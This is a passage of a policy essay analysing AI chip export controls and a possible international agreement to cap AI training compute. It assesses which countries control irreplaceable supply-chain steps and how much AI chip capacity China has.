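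Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think 50,000 would have covered much of the commercial demand in most of these countries. But the rule mentioned no way to move from the middle group to the favoured one, and they wanted a clearer route, partly to counter the impression that American policy was meant to shut out the Global South permanently. The November 2026 rule could strengthen that impression. It requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil because the chips might be sent on to China.

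China has its own interests in speaking for these countries, since it hosts the new organisation and would benefit if the controls ended. The 29 signatures do not show that the members reject chip controls, because joining requires little of them and China is offering developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses. China's stated principles are also hard to reconcile with the council in Scher and colleagues' draft, where China and the United States would each have a veto. In Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026), Mao says that AI should not belong to the major powers.

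Still, the concern about dependence is legitimate, and an agreement could address much of it. The parties could give importing countries seats on the governing body and guarantee them a share of new chips, and the registry could cover American data centres as fully as Chinese ones. The suppliers would lose some power, because they could not threaten to withhold chips they had guaranteed. If China received such an offer and still refused to open its fabs to inspectors from a UN body, that would suggest it objected to the limits themselves as well as to being excluded.

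### Rivalry and trust

People who want an AI safety agreement with China have another reason to be wary of export controls, because the registry and location checks that could verify a treaty are the same tools that Congress is promoting to defend America's advantage. Chinese officials would have to believe that the United States would use the data only to check compliance, after years of using similar data to hold back their industry. Winter-Levy reports a related worry that the United Arab Emirates' and India's tentative cooperation on AI safety "could quickly evaporate" if the United States restricted their access to chips and models.

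China's reaction to the November rule gives this objection some support. The foreign ministry said the rule ran counter to understandings between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry threatening countermeasures if the United States persists.

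Yet the rule did not stop Trump and Xi from reaching their understanding on military AI, and Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect it (AsiaOne). Chip disputes evidently don't prevent all cooperation. But the understanding doesn't require either side to admit inspectors, so it provides little evidence about whether China would trust the United States with its factory records. What happens to the planned channel for reporting AI incidents would be a clearer sign. If China suspended it in retaliation, the objection would look much stronger.

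Supporters of the controls can also argue that the United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections. Whether that would work depends on which chips it offers. The H200 episode suggests that access to older chips would not win much in return, but the complaints from Tencent and Alibaba suggest that access to better ones would.

### What the critics would use instead

Chatham House would keep export controls but add three other controls. Governments would set compute thresholds for training, control who can use a model, for what and on what scale, and verify who reaches frontier systems through the cloud. Evading all three should be much harder than evading one. Allies would have to share the system, because separate national rules leave gaps between jurisdictions.

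Compute thresholds depend heavily on knowing where chips are, because a developer could report every run in its declared data centres and still train a forbidden model on hidden chips. Data-centre rules have the same gap, since inspectors can check security and records only at sites they know about.

Controls on the use of AI models need less information about chips than chip controls do. A company that runs a model on its own servers can identify its customers, refuse dangerous requests and detect when someone is collecting huge numbers of answers to copy the model. These safeguards stop working once a developer publishes the weights. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would just fit in the memory of ten Nvidia B300 chips. Anyone with a small cluster can run such a model without a provider watching,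 so governments could control its use only by controlling the hardware.

Cloud checks fall in between. A regulator can require known providers to identify large customers, and the providers can see how much computing power each customer rents. But the regulator needs a reasonably complete list of providers, including those abroad. A chip registry would reveal companies that had bought thousands of chips but never registered as a cloud service.

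Common standards for models would fit China's call for aligned technical rules, and CNAS also wants the United States to work through standard-setting bodies, particularly on data-centre security. Governments could agree on tests for dangerous abilities and ban the sale of models that failed. They could enforce this without locating chips, because testers need only the model. However, they would not learn of a model that its developer kept for internal use, and if a model failed a test after its weights were published, the weights could not be recalled.

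Agreements between developers could start sooner than a treaty, since a few companies train most of the largest models. Winter-Levy notes that American companies have already published voluntary safety frameworks. Companies could go further by testing one another's models, admitting outside auditors and agreeing to stop at certain capabilities. Contracts and national law could help enforce these promises, and employees might report violations. But a company that refused to sign could keep training unless chipmakers and cloud providers cut it off, and they would need to know which chips it was using. A secret government project would be even harder to reach, because it might have had no dealings with the other companies.

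## Which countries control a step that others cannot replace

Supporters of chip controls usually say that a few countries would be enough to enforce them, but they name different ones. Belfield lists the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Khan, writing in January 2021, also counted Germany and the United Kingdom among the countries with an advantage in making advanced chips. Both lists are based on where the leading companies are located, which doesn't show how much each country could weaken the controls by not taking part.

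A stricter test is to consider each state in turn and suppose that it stays out of the agreement and sells freely while every other supplier joins. Could non-parties then get enough AI chips to break the agreement, and how soon? If the agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, they would need about 12,000 H100s to complete such a run in 100 days. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, they would need about 120.

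Whether one country can block a step depends on how many suppliers the step has. The Netherlands can stop sales of new EUV machines by itself, because only ASML makes them. No single government can cut off supplies of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because three companies make it in several countries and a buyer needs only one willing seller. A country with a small share of a divided market can therefore seriously weaken an agreement by staying out of it, even though its participation alone would not be enough to halt production.

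### What TSMC's share measures

Many arguments for chip controls rely on the claim that TSMC makes 90% of the world's AI chips. PauseAI makes this claim, but it counts every chip made at 7 nanometres or finer as a modern AI chip, which would include phone and PC processors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that analysts often put TSMC's share of advanced manufacturing capacity at roughly 90%, and that this figure may include 7-nanometre production. Leading AI chips use finer processes, and for capacity at 5 nanometres and below, Epoch AI assumes a TSMC share of 85% to 95%.

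TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That revenue covers all chips made for other companies, from simple power controllers to AI processors. In the same ranking, Samsung had 5.9% and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had 5.4%, as reported by 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. Samsung has EUV machines and SMIC does not, so their similar revenue doesn't mean they could make equally good AI processors.

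For an agreement, the capacity outside TSMC matters more than TSMC's share. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor output in 2025. If TSMC has 85–95% of the capacity, other manufacturers have 5–15%, which is roughly what those four companies needed. In principle, Samsung and Intel could make most of the world's AI processors if they turned away their other customers. But designers would have to redesign each chip for the new fab, so the switch would probably take 18 months to two years, including production.

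Packaging is harder to replace. The same four designers used over 90% of the world's capacity for TSMC's CoWoS packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative with comparable scale or yield. TSMC took two years to expand from 13,000–16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000, and analysts expected it to reach 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026. A rival would first have to get the process working, so it would probably need several years to match TSMC.

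Breaking an agreement takes far less packaging capacity than TSMC has, though. If each packaging wafer yields 25 finished chips, 12,000 chips need 480 wafers, or about 0.5% of a month's output at 100,000 wafers per month. A packaging line too small to matter commercially could produce that many.

### The Netherlands: a supplier of machines

According to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year. ASML is also the main maker of immersion machines, an older kind of lithography machine that uses deep ultraviolet light, and its only competitor in that market is Japan's Nikon. Chipmakers use immersion machines for processes from 40 down to 7 nanometres.

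ASML depends on parts made in Germany and the United States. In Germany, Zeiss is the only maker of the mirrors and Trumpf supplies the lasers, while ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego. According to ASML's annual report, as quoted by longform.social, the company "would be materially unable to conduct its business" without enough production from Zeiss. If Germany and the United States joined an agreement without the Netherlands and withheld these parts, ASML could sell only the machines it had already finished or had parts for.

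Even one machine could matter. ASML's *Strategic report* says that its current standard EUV model can process 230 wafers an hour. Suppose the machine runs 70% of the time and each wafer needs 15 passes, one for each layer printed with EUV light:

230 × 8,760 hours × 0.7 / 15 ≈ 94,000 wafers a year

At 50 good chips per wafer, that is about 4.7 million H100-sized processors. Real fabs would get less out of the machine, partly because harder patterns need longer exposure, but even a tenth of this output would far exceed what a forbidden training run requires. Stopping most of ASML's exports to non-parties would therefore achieve little if one machine reached a fab that could use it.

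A non-party that bought lithography machines would also need machines for etching, coating and inspection. These come mainly from the United States and Japan, which in this scenario have joined the agreement and refuse to sell. It would also need engineers who could tune the process and a source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC took about three and a half years from the start of construction to reach volume production at its first Arizona fab, even with every supplier willing to help. A non-party starting from nothing would probably need at least five years, while one that already ran an advanced fab might need two or three.

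The waiting list adds to the delay. At the end of 2025, ASML had orders worth €38.8 billion, more than a full year's sales. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly another 30% in 2028. If both increases applied to EUV machines, output would rise from about 70 a year to about 118. Every machine ASML sold to a non-party would leave TSMC, Samsung or another customer short, so the other parties would probably notice.

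Dutch sales could help existing fabs outside the agreement much sooner. ASML's engineers work at customers' plants, and some repairs depend on experience that nobody has automated. If the Netherlands kept letting ASML send engineers and spare parts, a non-party's machines would keep running. ASML could also sell new immersion machines to fabs whose staff already knew how to use them. Tom's Hardware reports that 33% of the machines ASML sold in 2025, by number, went to China, all for older production processes. How much this helps depends on whether China has joined, since it has most of the advanced fabs likely to be outside an agreement among allies.

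So the Netherlands is essential to a long agreement, but its participation would not determine whether one works in the first year or two. Dylan describes three proposed substitutes for EUV, and none looks close to ready. The best known is nanoimprint, which uses a stamp to press the pattern onto the wafer. Canon has invested in it for years, but stamps with such fine detail still wear out.

The Netherlands also shares legal power over these machines with the United States. The Dutch government issues ASML's export licences, and Bradford, Li and Waxman, in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, expect the EU to keep relying largely on national measures of this kind. But in October 2023 the United States claimed authority over exports of some less advanced immersion machines that contained any American content at all, and in December 2024 it used the foreign direct product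 rule to control further sales. The US government could therefore forbid ASML's exports even if the Dutch government allowed them, and could back the order by stopping the supply of Cymer's light sources.

### South Korea: a supplier of memory

Two South Korean companies had about 83% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. SK Hynix had 50% and Samsung 33%, while the American company Micron had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung had only 15% a year earlier, and the bank UBS expects it to overtake SK Hynix in 2027, with 41% of HBM capacity shipped against 39%. Together, the two would still ship 80%.

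Samsung's rise suggests that an established memory maker can replace much of a rival's output in about a year, but a newcomer would find it harder. Even SK Hynix had signal problems in its newest generation, HBM4, that delayed customers' approval and pushed volume production back to the third quarter of 2026. China's CXMT had 10% of the market for ordinary DRAM, the type of memory chip that HBM makers stack, but Counterpoint's HBM ranking includes only the three established companies. Counterpoint expects most major new memory fabs to start production only in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

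If South Korea stayed out, a non-party with processors but no memory could finish its chips almost at once. Bernstein, an investment firm, estimated Samsung's HBM sales in the third quarter of 2026 at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion, based on Korean export records. DRAM of all kinds sold for an average of $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte. Suppose HBM cost three times as much, $45 per gigabyte. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the memory for 12,000 of them would cost:

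12,000 × 80 × $45 ≈ $43 million

That is about 0.3% of the two companies' quarterly HBM sales, or six hours' worth. They sell enough memory for 120 chips in less than four minutes. Packaging and testing take about eight weeks, so a buyer that had the processors and a packaging line could produce finished chips within about three months.

Buyers have already shown that they can stockpile quickly. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the HBM supply went to buyers or uses other than the four big American designers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. That fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling before American controls took effect. Epoch AI warns that a single quarter's figure is uncertain and that the 38% also includes estimation errors, so not all of this memory went to China. But a state that announced a year in advance that it would stop selling would give buyers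 plenty of time to stockpile.

South Korea could also supply buyers that had no processors. Samsung makes advanced chips for other companies, makes HBM, and has its own packaging lines. Its contract fabs took in $3.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If wafers sold for $17,500 each, a typical price for TSMC's 5-nanometre process, 1% of that revenue would equal about 1,900 wafers. At 50 good chips per wafer, those would yield about 93,000 AI processors, or about 46,000 at half that yield.

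Newly designed chips would probably take up to two years to produce, but Samsung could deliver chips of a design it was already producing much sooner. Meanwhile, the other parties could cut South Korea off from machines, spare parts and chemicals. Samsung's output would fall, but probably only after it had delivered more than 12,000 chips.

South Korea therefore fails the test within months if a non-party already has processors, and within about two years if none does. An agreement meant to stop production needs to cover both the memory plants and Samsung's fabs.

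### Malaysia: an assembly site

Malaysia received 22% of South Korea's HBM exports in September 2026. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that Bernstein attributes much of this to a large increase in shipments from SK Hynix. Export records show that the memory went to Malaysia, but not whether a company there packaged it, tested it or only stored it. Malaysia is on neither Belfield's list nor Khan's, even though valuable AI components pass through it.

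If every other supplier joined an agreement and Malaysia stayed out, the parties would stop deliveries to Malaysia on the first day. Malaysia has no fab that makes leading AI processors and no plant that makes high-bandwidth memory, so its companies could not replace the parts they used up. Non-parties could get only the parts already in Malaysia.

That could be enough memory for roughly 90,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. A third of the Korean companies' estimated sales for the quarter is about $5.4 billion, and 22% of that is $1.2 billion, which would buy about 27 million gigabytes at $45 per gigabyte. This is a worst case, because the memory would be useless without 90,000 sets of processors, and those might be in Taiwan. If the processors were also in Malaysia, plants there could perhaps finish the chips in a couple of months.

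The parties could reduce the risk by sending components in small batches, but this would not make Malaysia safe under a 10^26 limit, let alone a lower one. Even one week's memory would be enough for about 20,000 B300s, each faster than an H100. The parties would have to station inspectors at the plants or move the work to countries that had joined.

The parties to an agreement could move the work done in Malaysia elsewhere. Companies would need perhaps one to two years to build new lines, depending on how much of the work was advanced packaging, and the world would make fewer AI chips in the meantime. That would be a heavy loss for countries trying to win an AI race, but much less of a problem for parties that had just agreed to limit AI. Malaysia could help outsiders only once, soon after the agreement began, while South Korea could keep supplying them.

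### Taiwan, the United States and the other suppliers

Taiwan would fail the test faster than any other manufacturing state, because finished AI chips leave its packaging plants every day. It would still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Micron makes some of its memory in Taiwan, and the packaging plants have more in stock. If South Korea and the United States refused to send more, output would drop sharply once these supplies ran out, but the chips already in production could be enough.

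Suppliers can hold very large stocks of finished chips. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200s on hand at the end of 2025. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so that many could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in less than two days. An agreement would have to cover finished chips in every supplier's warehouses, in any country, from the start.

The United States has an even larger stock of chips in its data centres, so if it stayed out of an agreement it could immediately sell or rent them to outsiders. It also supplies much of what other countries need to make new chips. Synopsys and Cadence lead in chip design software, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make machines for etching, adding layers and inspecting wafers. Replacing the machines would take years. Chip designs are a weaker chokepoint, because a fab that already has the files and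 photomasks for a chip can keep making it without the designer's help.

The United States can restrict exports of AI chips made in other countries. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all use American machines and software, so the foreign direct product rule can apply to the chips they make. In principle, the United States could use this rule to forbid most of the world's AI chip exports. But American export law does not give inspectors a right to enter plants in Taiwan or South Korea, and the authorities there control what leaves their ports. The legal power to forbid exports does not guarantee that those governments would cooperate.

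Japan supplies materials as well as machines. PauseAI lists Japan's Shin-Etsu and Sumco among the leading makers of silicon wafers, along with Germany's Siltronic. It also lists Japan's JSR, Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, and DuPont of the United States, among the leading makers of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats each wafer. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply photoresist for EUV lithography. Photoresist usually expires within a year, so a fab can't store enough for a long embargo. Switching to a new supplier might take a year or more, because engineers have to adjust the process to the new photoresist.

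If Japan stayed out of an agreement, its materials could keep fabs running in other countries outside it, and Nikon could sell those fabs immersion lithography machines if ASML refused to. Neither would give AI chips to a country without an advanced fab. Japan also hosts one of Micron's main memory plants, in Hiroshima. The United States could forbid Micron from selling the plant's output, but inspectors would need Japan's permission to count it.

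Germany, unlike South Korea, would matter more inside an agreement than outside it. By joining, it could stop ASML from building EUV machines by withholding Zeiss mirrors and Trumpf lasers. If it stayed out, it could do little for other countries outside the agreement, because a buyer of those parts would still need the light source and the rest of the machine. Selling the parts would matter over many years, however, because they could shorten another country's attempt to build its own machine. Britain is less important than Germany because its main contribution is Arm's designs for general-purpose processors, and companies that have licensed them already have the files.

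China's position depends mostly on how many AI chips its industry can make. China also refines nearly all the gallium and most of the rare earths produced worldwide. A silicon AI processor needs hardly any gallium, but some power supplies and optical links in data centres use it, and chipmaking machines contain magnets made with rare earths. China could slow the parties' production by withholding these materials. That would hurt their economies, but it would not give a non-party more chips, and other countries could open refineries within a few years.

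### New plants in Arizona, Japan and Europe

When Khan wrote in 2021, American designers had no leading-edge factory in the United States that would make their chips. GlobalFoundries had stopped developing finer processes in 2018, and Intel mostly made its own products. TSMC's first Arizona fab began volume production in late 2024 with a 4-nanometre process. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Blackwell processors made there, but the processors still had to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, planned to open a plant in Arizona in 2028, and SK Hynix had similar plans for HBM in Indiana.

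Once the packaging plants are running, the United States could turn Arizona's wafers into finished AI chips at home. It would then need Taiwan less and could do more damage to a suppliers' club by staying out or leaving, so its commitment would matter more. Taiwan would stay on the list because it would keep most of TSMC's capacity and could still supply countries outside the club.

Japan is gaining fabs as well. TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto makes chips at 12 to 28 nanometres, which is too coarse for leading AI processors. Rapidus, a company backed by the Japanese government, aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027. If it succeeds, Japan will have both advanced processors and Micron's memory in the country, and the result of the test will be much worse. Rapidus is new to manufacturing, so its yields could stay low for some time, but 12,000 processors would fit on only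 a few hundred wafers.

In Europe, Intel uses EUV machines at a fab in Ireland. Because Intel is an American company and the fab relies on American equipment, the United States could stop the fab's sales without Ireland passing a law, though inspectors would still need access to the site. TSMC and three European companies are building a fab in Dresden for chips at 12 to 28 nanometres and plan to start production in 2027.

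Under a 10^24 limit, the parties would probably have to watch the less advanced plants in Dresden and Kumamoto too. PauseAI points out that the American company Groq has sold an AI chip made at 14 nanometres. That chip also works without HBM, because it keeps data in memory on the processor itself. It suits running models much better than training them, and a large model needs hundreds of such chips. Still, it shows that a designer who accepts much weaker hardware can avoid EUV machines, HBM and advanced packaging all at once.

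The new plants therefore add states to the list. Companies and governments are funding them to reduce their dependence on Taiwan, so fewer steps will stop if one government refuses to cooperate.

### Stopping production and monitoring it

An agreement to stop all production of new AI chips needs every state that could finish chips for outsiders or keep fabs outside the agreement supplied. In late 2026, those states are the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and China. An agreement meant to last more than a few years also needs the Netherlands, since Dutch machines would otherwise equip new fabs. Germany is a useful safeguard because it could stop production of EUV machines if the Dutch government would not.

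A smaller group of countries could still cut production sharply. Taiwan alone could stop nearly all CoWoS packaging, and South Korea alone could cut off more than four-fifths of the HBM supply, measured by revenue. Either action would slow the largest AI projects within months. But the remaining production would be enough for someone to break an agreement that sets a fixed limit on training. Micron, for instance, earns 18% of HBM revenue and makes far more memory than 12,000 H100s need.

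Monitoring requires access to more places, because inspectors have to compare what leaves one plant with what arrives at the next. If Malaysia refused inspectors, they could lose track of more than a fifth of a month's Korean memory exports until the finished chips left the country. A refusal by Ireland, or by any country that hosts a new packaging plant, would leave a similar gap. These countries can't keep production going without the others, so the parties can tell them to admit inspectors or lose the work. The parties could not easily make the same demand of South Korea or Taiwan, because moving the work elsewhere would take years.

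The replacement times in the table are rough estimates for restoring production at a similar scale. A few thousand chips would take less time.

| State | Production role | If it stayed out and sold freely | Time to replace its part | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, design software, machines, EUV light source, Micron, fabs in Arizona | Existing chips at once; support for new production | Years for machines; a year or more for designs | Stopping and monitoring |
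| Taiwan | TSMC's fabs and nearly all CoWoS packaging; some Micron memory | Finished chips at once, fewer as memory ran out | 18 months to 2 years for processors; probably longer for packaging | Stopping and monitoring |
| South Korea | 83% of HBM revenue (second quarter of 2026); Samsung's fabs and packaging | Memory at once; complete chips within about 2 years | Until at least 2028 for memory | Stopping and monitoring |
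| Japan | Photoresist, wafers, machines; Micron's Hiroshima plant | Outside fabs could keep running | A year or more for materials; years for machines | Stopping and monitoring |
| China | Its own fabs and memory makers; gallium and rare earths | Depends on its own chip output | A few years for raw materials | Stopping and monitoring |
| Netherlands | All EUV machines and most immersion machines | Help for existing fabs within months; chips from new fabs after about 5 years | Many years | Stopping in the long run; tracking machines |
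| Germany | EUV mirrors and lasers; some wafers | Little without the rest of the machine | Many years | Safeguard for stopping EUV machines |
| Ireland | Intel's EUV fab | Little without American equipment and outside memory | 18 months to 2 years | Monitoring |
| Malaysia | Handling or assembly of AI components | One leak from stocks in the country | Perhaps 1 to 2 years | Monitoring, while the work stays there |

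## Whether China can make enough AI chips on its own

If the other chipmaking countries formed an agreement without China, Chinese factories could undermine it by replacing the chips that members refused to sell. How many chips China would need depends on the agreement's purpose. Keeping pace with American companies takes millions of chips a year, while breaking a 10^26 FLOP limit on training takes only about 12,000 H100s.

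### Output in 2026

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips and sells them under the name Ascend. In mid-2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million of them that year, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia would produce 5.9 million. The newest model, the Ascend 950, performs about 10^15 8-bit operations per second, half as many as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware ranks one version of the 950 higher, between the H100 and the H200, but Huawei's immature software probably slows it somewhat in practice.

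Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% within the estimate's range. Its share of world production is lower, because Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips. If Nvidia accounts for two-thirds of the world's new computing power, the total is about 35 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's share is 2.5%. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei provides about 80% of China's domestic output, so all Chinese designers together would produce about 1.1 million, or 3% of the world total. China's share stays between 2% and 4% if Nvidia's is anywhere from half to four-fifths.

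Much of this output relies on foreign memory. The table uses Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 and its method of converting chips to H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Units | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from stockpiles | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
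| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Without the foreign memory, Huawei would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and even that may be too high for 2026. In late November, 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) relayed broker research that expected the 950DT to be available in volume only at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet.

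Huawei is moving faster on design. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. At 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, the 960DT would match Nvidia's H100 about four and a half years after the H100 first shipped.

### SMIC's process and yields

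SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the processors for the 950. Its most advanced process in mass production is N+3, which TechInsights identified by taking apart a Huawei phone processor (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, describe N+3 as a third-generation 7-nanometre process with the density of TSMC's N6. N+3 fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

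Without EUV machines, SMIC prints the finest layers in several passes on older equipment. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that yields on large AI processors will be too low for SMIC's N+3 process to be a viable way to make them.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but simple arithmetic shows why size matters. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a yield of 70%, which implies a D of about 0.0026. At the same defect density, larger dies would do much worse:

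| Die | Area | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Two-die chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 18% | 14 | 7 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% | 50 | 25 |

This is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950. A yield of 35% would be poor for a commercial fab, but a government that wants independence from foreign suppliers can pay for the waste. TechInsights' conclusion therefore looks too strong, at least for chips that combine several smaller dies.

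At 25 chips per wafer, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 3,600 wafers a month. Outside estimates of China's capacity for such chips vary widely, but all are well above 3,600. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that China's output is below 20,000 wafers a month and that the target is 100,000 within one to two years.

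Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, nevertheless consider SMIC the immediate constraint. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter. Phone processors use some of SMIC's advanced capacity, and smaller designers such as Cambricon and Biren may well struggle to get wafers even if Huawei has enough.

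### The processors from TSMC

Counts of Huawei's Ascend chips have made SMIC's output look larger than it was. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, that found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. American rules had barred TSMC from making such processors for Huawei since 2020. According to Epoch AI, Huawei evaded the rules in 2024 by buying about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI calls a shell company. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, has denied doing business with Huawei.

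If a wafer cost $10,000 and yielded 50 good dies, that $500 million would buy 2.5 million dies. Epoch AI estimates that from late 2024 to the end of 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 of its older 910B chips, with one die each, and 610,000 910Cs, with two. Those chips contain about 1.5 million dies, so TSMC could in principle have made all of them. But SMIC was also making Ascend dies, and nobody outside the companies knows the exact split.

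SemiAnalysis expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026, so Chinese output from 2027 onwards should be a much better guide to what China can make alone. The case is also a warning to the parties to an agreement, because a single customer obtained more than a year's supply from the world's most important fab by telling a false story.

### Memory is the tightest constraint

Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before American controls took effect. Epoch AI expects them to use up this stockpile in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on two Chinese makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC.

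The HBM shortage is already visible. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM. Huawei has reportedly told some that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which neither company may sell to China. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one HBM unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Huawei has also designed its own HBM. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the design has twice the data-pin density of the Korean companies' current products. This doesn't show that a factory can make it in volume.

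Epoch AI forecasts that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's. The forecast uses SemiAnalysis figures for CXMT's monthly wafer starts for HBM: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. CXMT can afford to expand. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.8 billion, seven times as much as a year earlier. But high prices for ordinary memory give CXMT less reason to switch wafers to HBM, which is harder to make.

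Epoch AI expects the weaker performance of Huawei's chips to become the main constraint around 2028. Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets domestically in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with 18 times as many Chinese wafers going to HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but it is still a lot of computing power.

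The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is more pessimistic about Huawei, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in output by 2027 would leave the company below half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of 880,000 for Huawei, because a hundred times that is 88 million, nearly four times Nvidia's output that year.

### A Chinese EUV machine and stacked chips

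SMIC's process will probably stay near its current transistor density until China can build its own EUV machines. TrendForce (2025) relays a Reuters report that Chinese engineers finished a prototype in early 2025, using components from older ASML machines. The prototype generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government was targeting 2028 for working chips, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* identifies copying Zeiss's mirrors as one of the biggest obstacles. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030.

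China would still be far from mass production after making a first working chip. Engineers would have to make the machine reliable, build more machines and tune a new process around them. This took ASML many years, even with Zeiss's help.

Huawei hopes to improve its chips without EUV by stacking layers of transistors, a method it calls LogicFolding. It plans to reach the equivalent of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, three years after TSMC (Fortune, 2026). The first Ascend AI chip with LogicFolding is due in 2030. Huawei is starting with phone processors because stacking compounds yield losses, which are greater for larger dies. If manufacturers stacked dies without testing them first, two phone-sized dies with a 70% yield would both work about half the time, while two 800 mm² dies with a 12% yield would both work about 1% of the time.

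China can still import most of the machines that bond the layers together. Epoch AI notes that the export controls do not cover bonding machines from the Dutch company Besi or the Austrian company EV Group. Chinese buyers accounted for just over a quarter of Besi's sales in early 2025 and 45% by the end of the year. An agreement to hold back Chinese chipmaking would need to cover these machines, so Austria's participation would also be useful.

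### What scarcity has done to Chinese AI

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than these production figures might suggest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed models on sale. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score matched one that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, so Raschka puts the gap at about three months. The gap to American laboratories may be larger, because they may have reached the same score earlier with private models.

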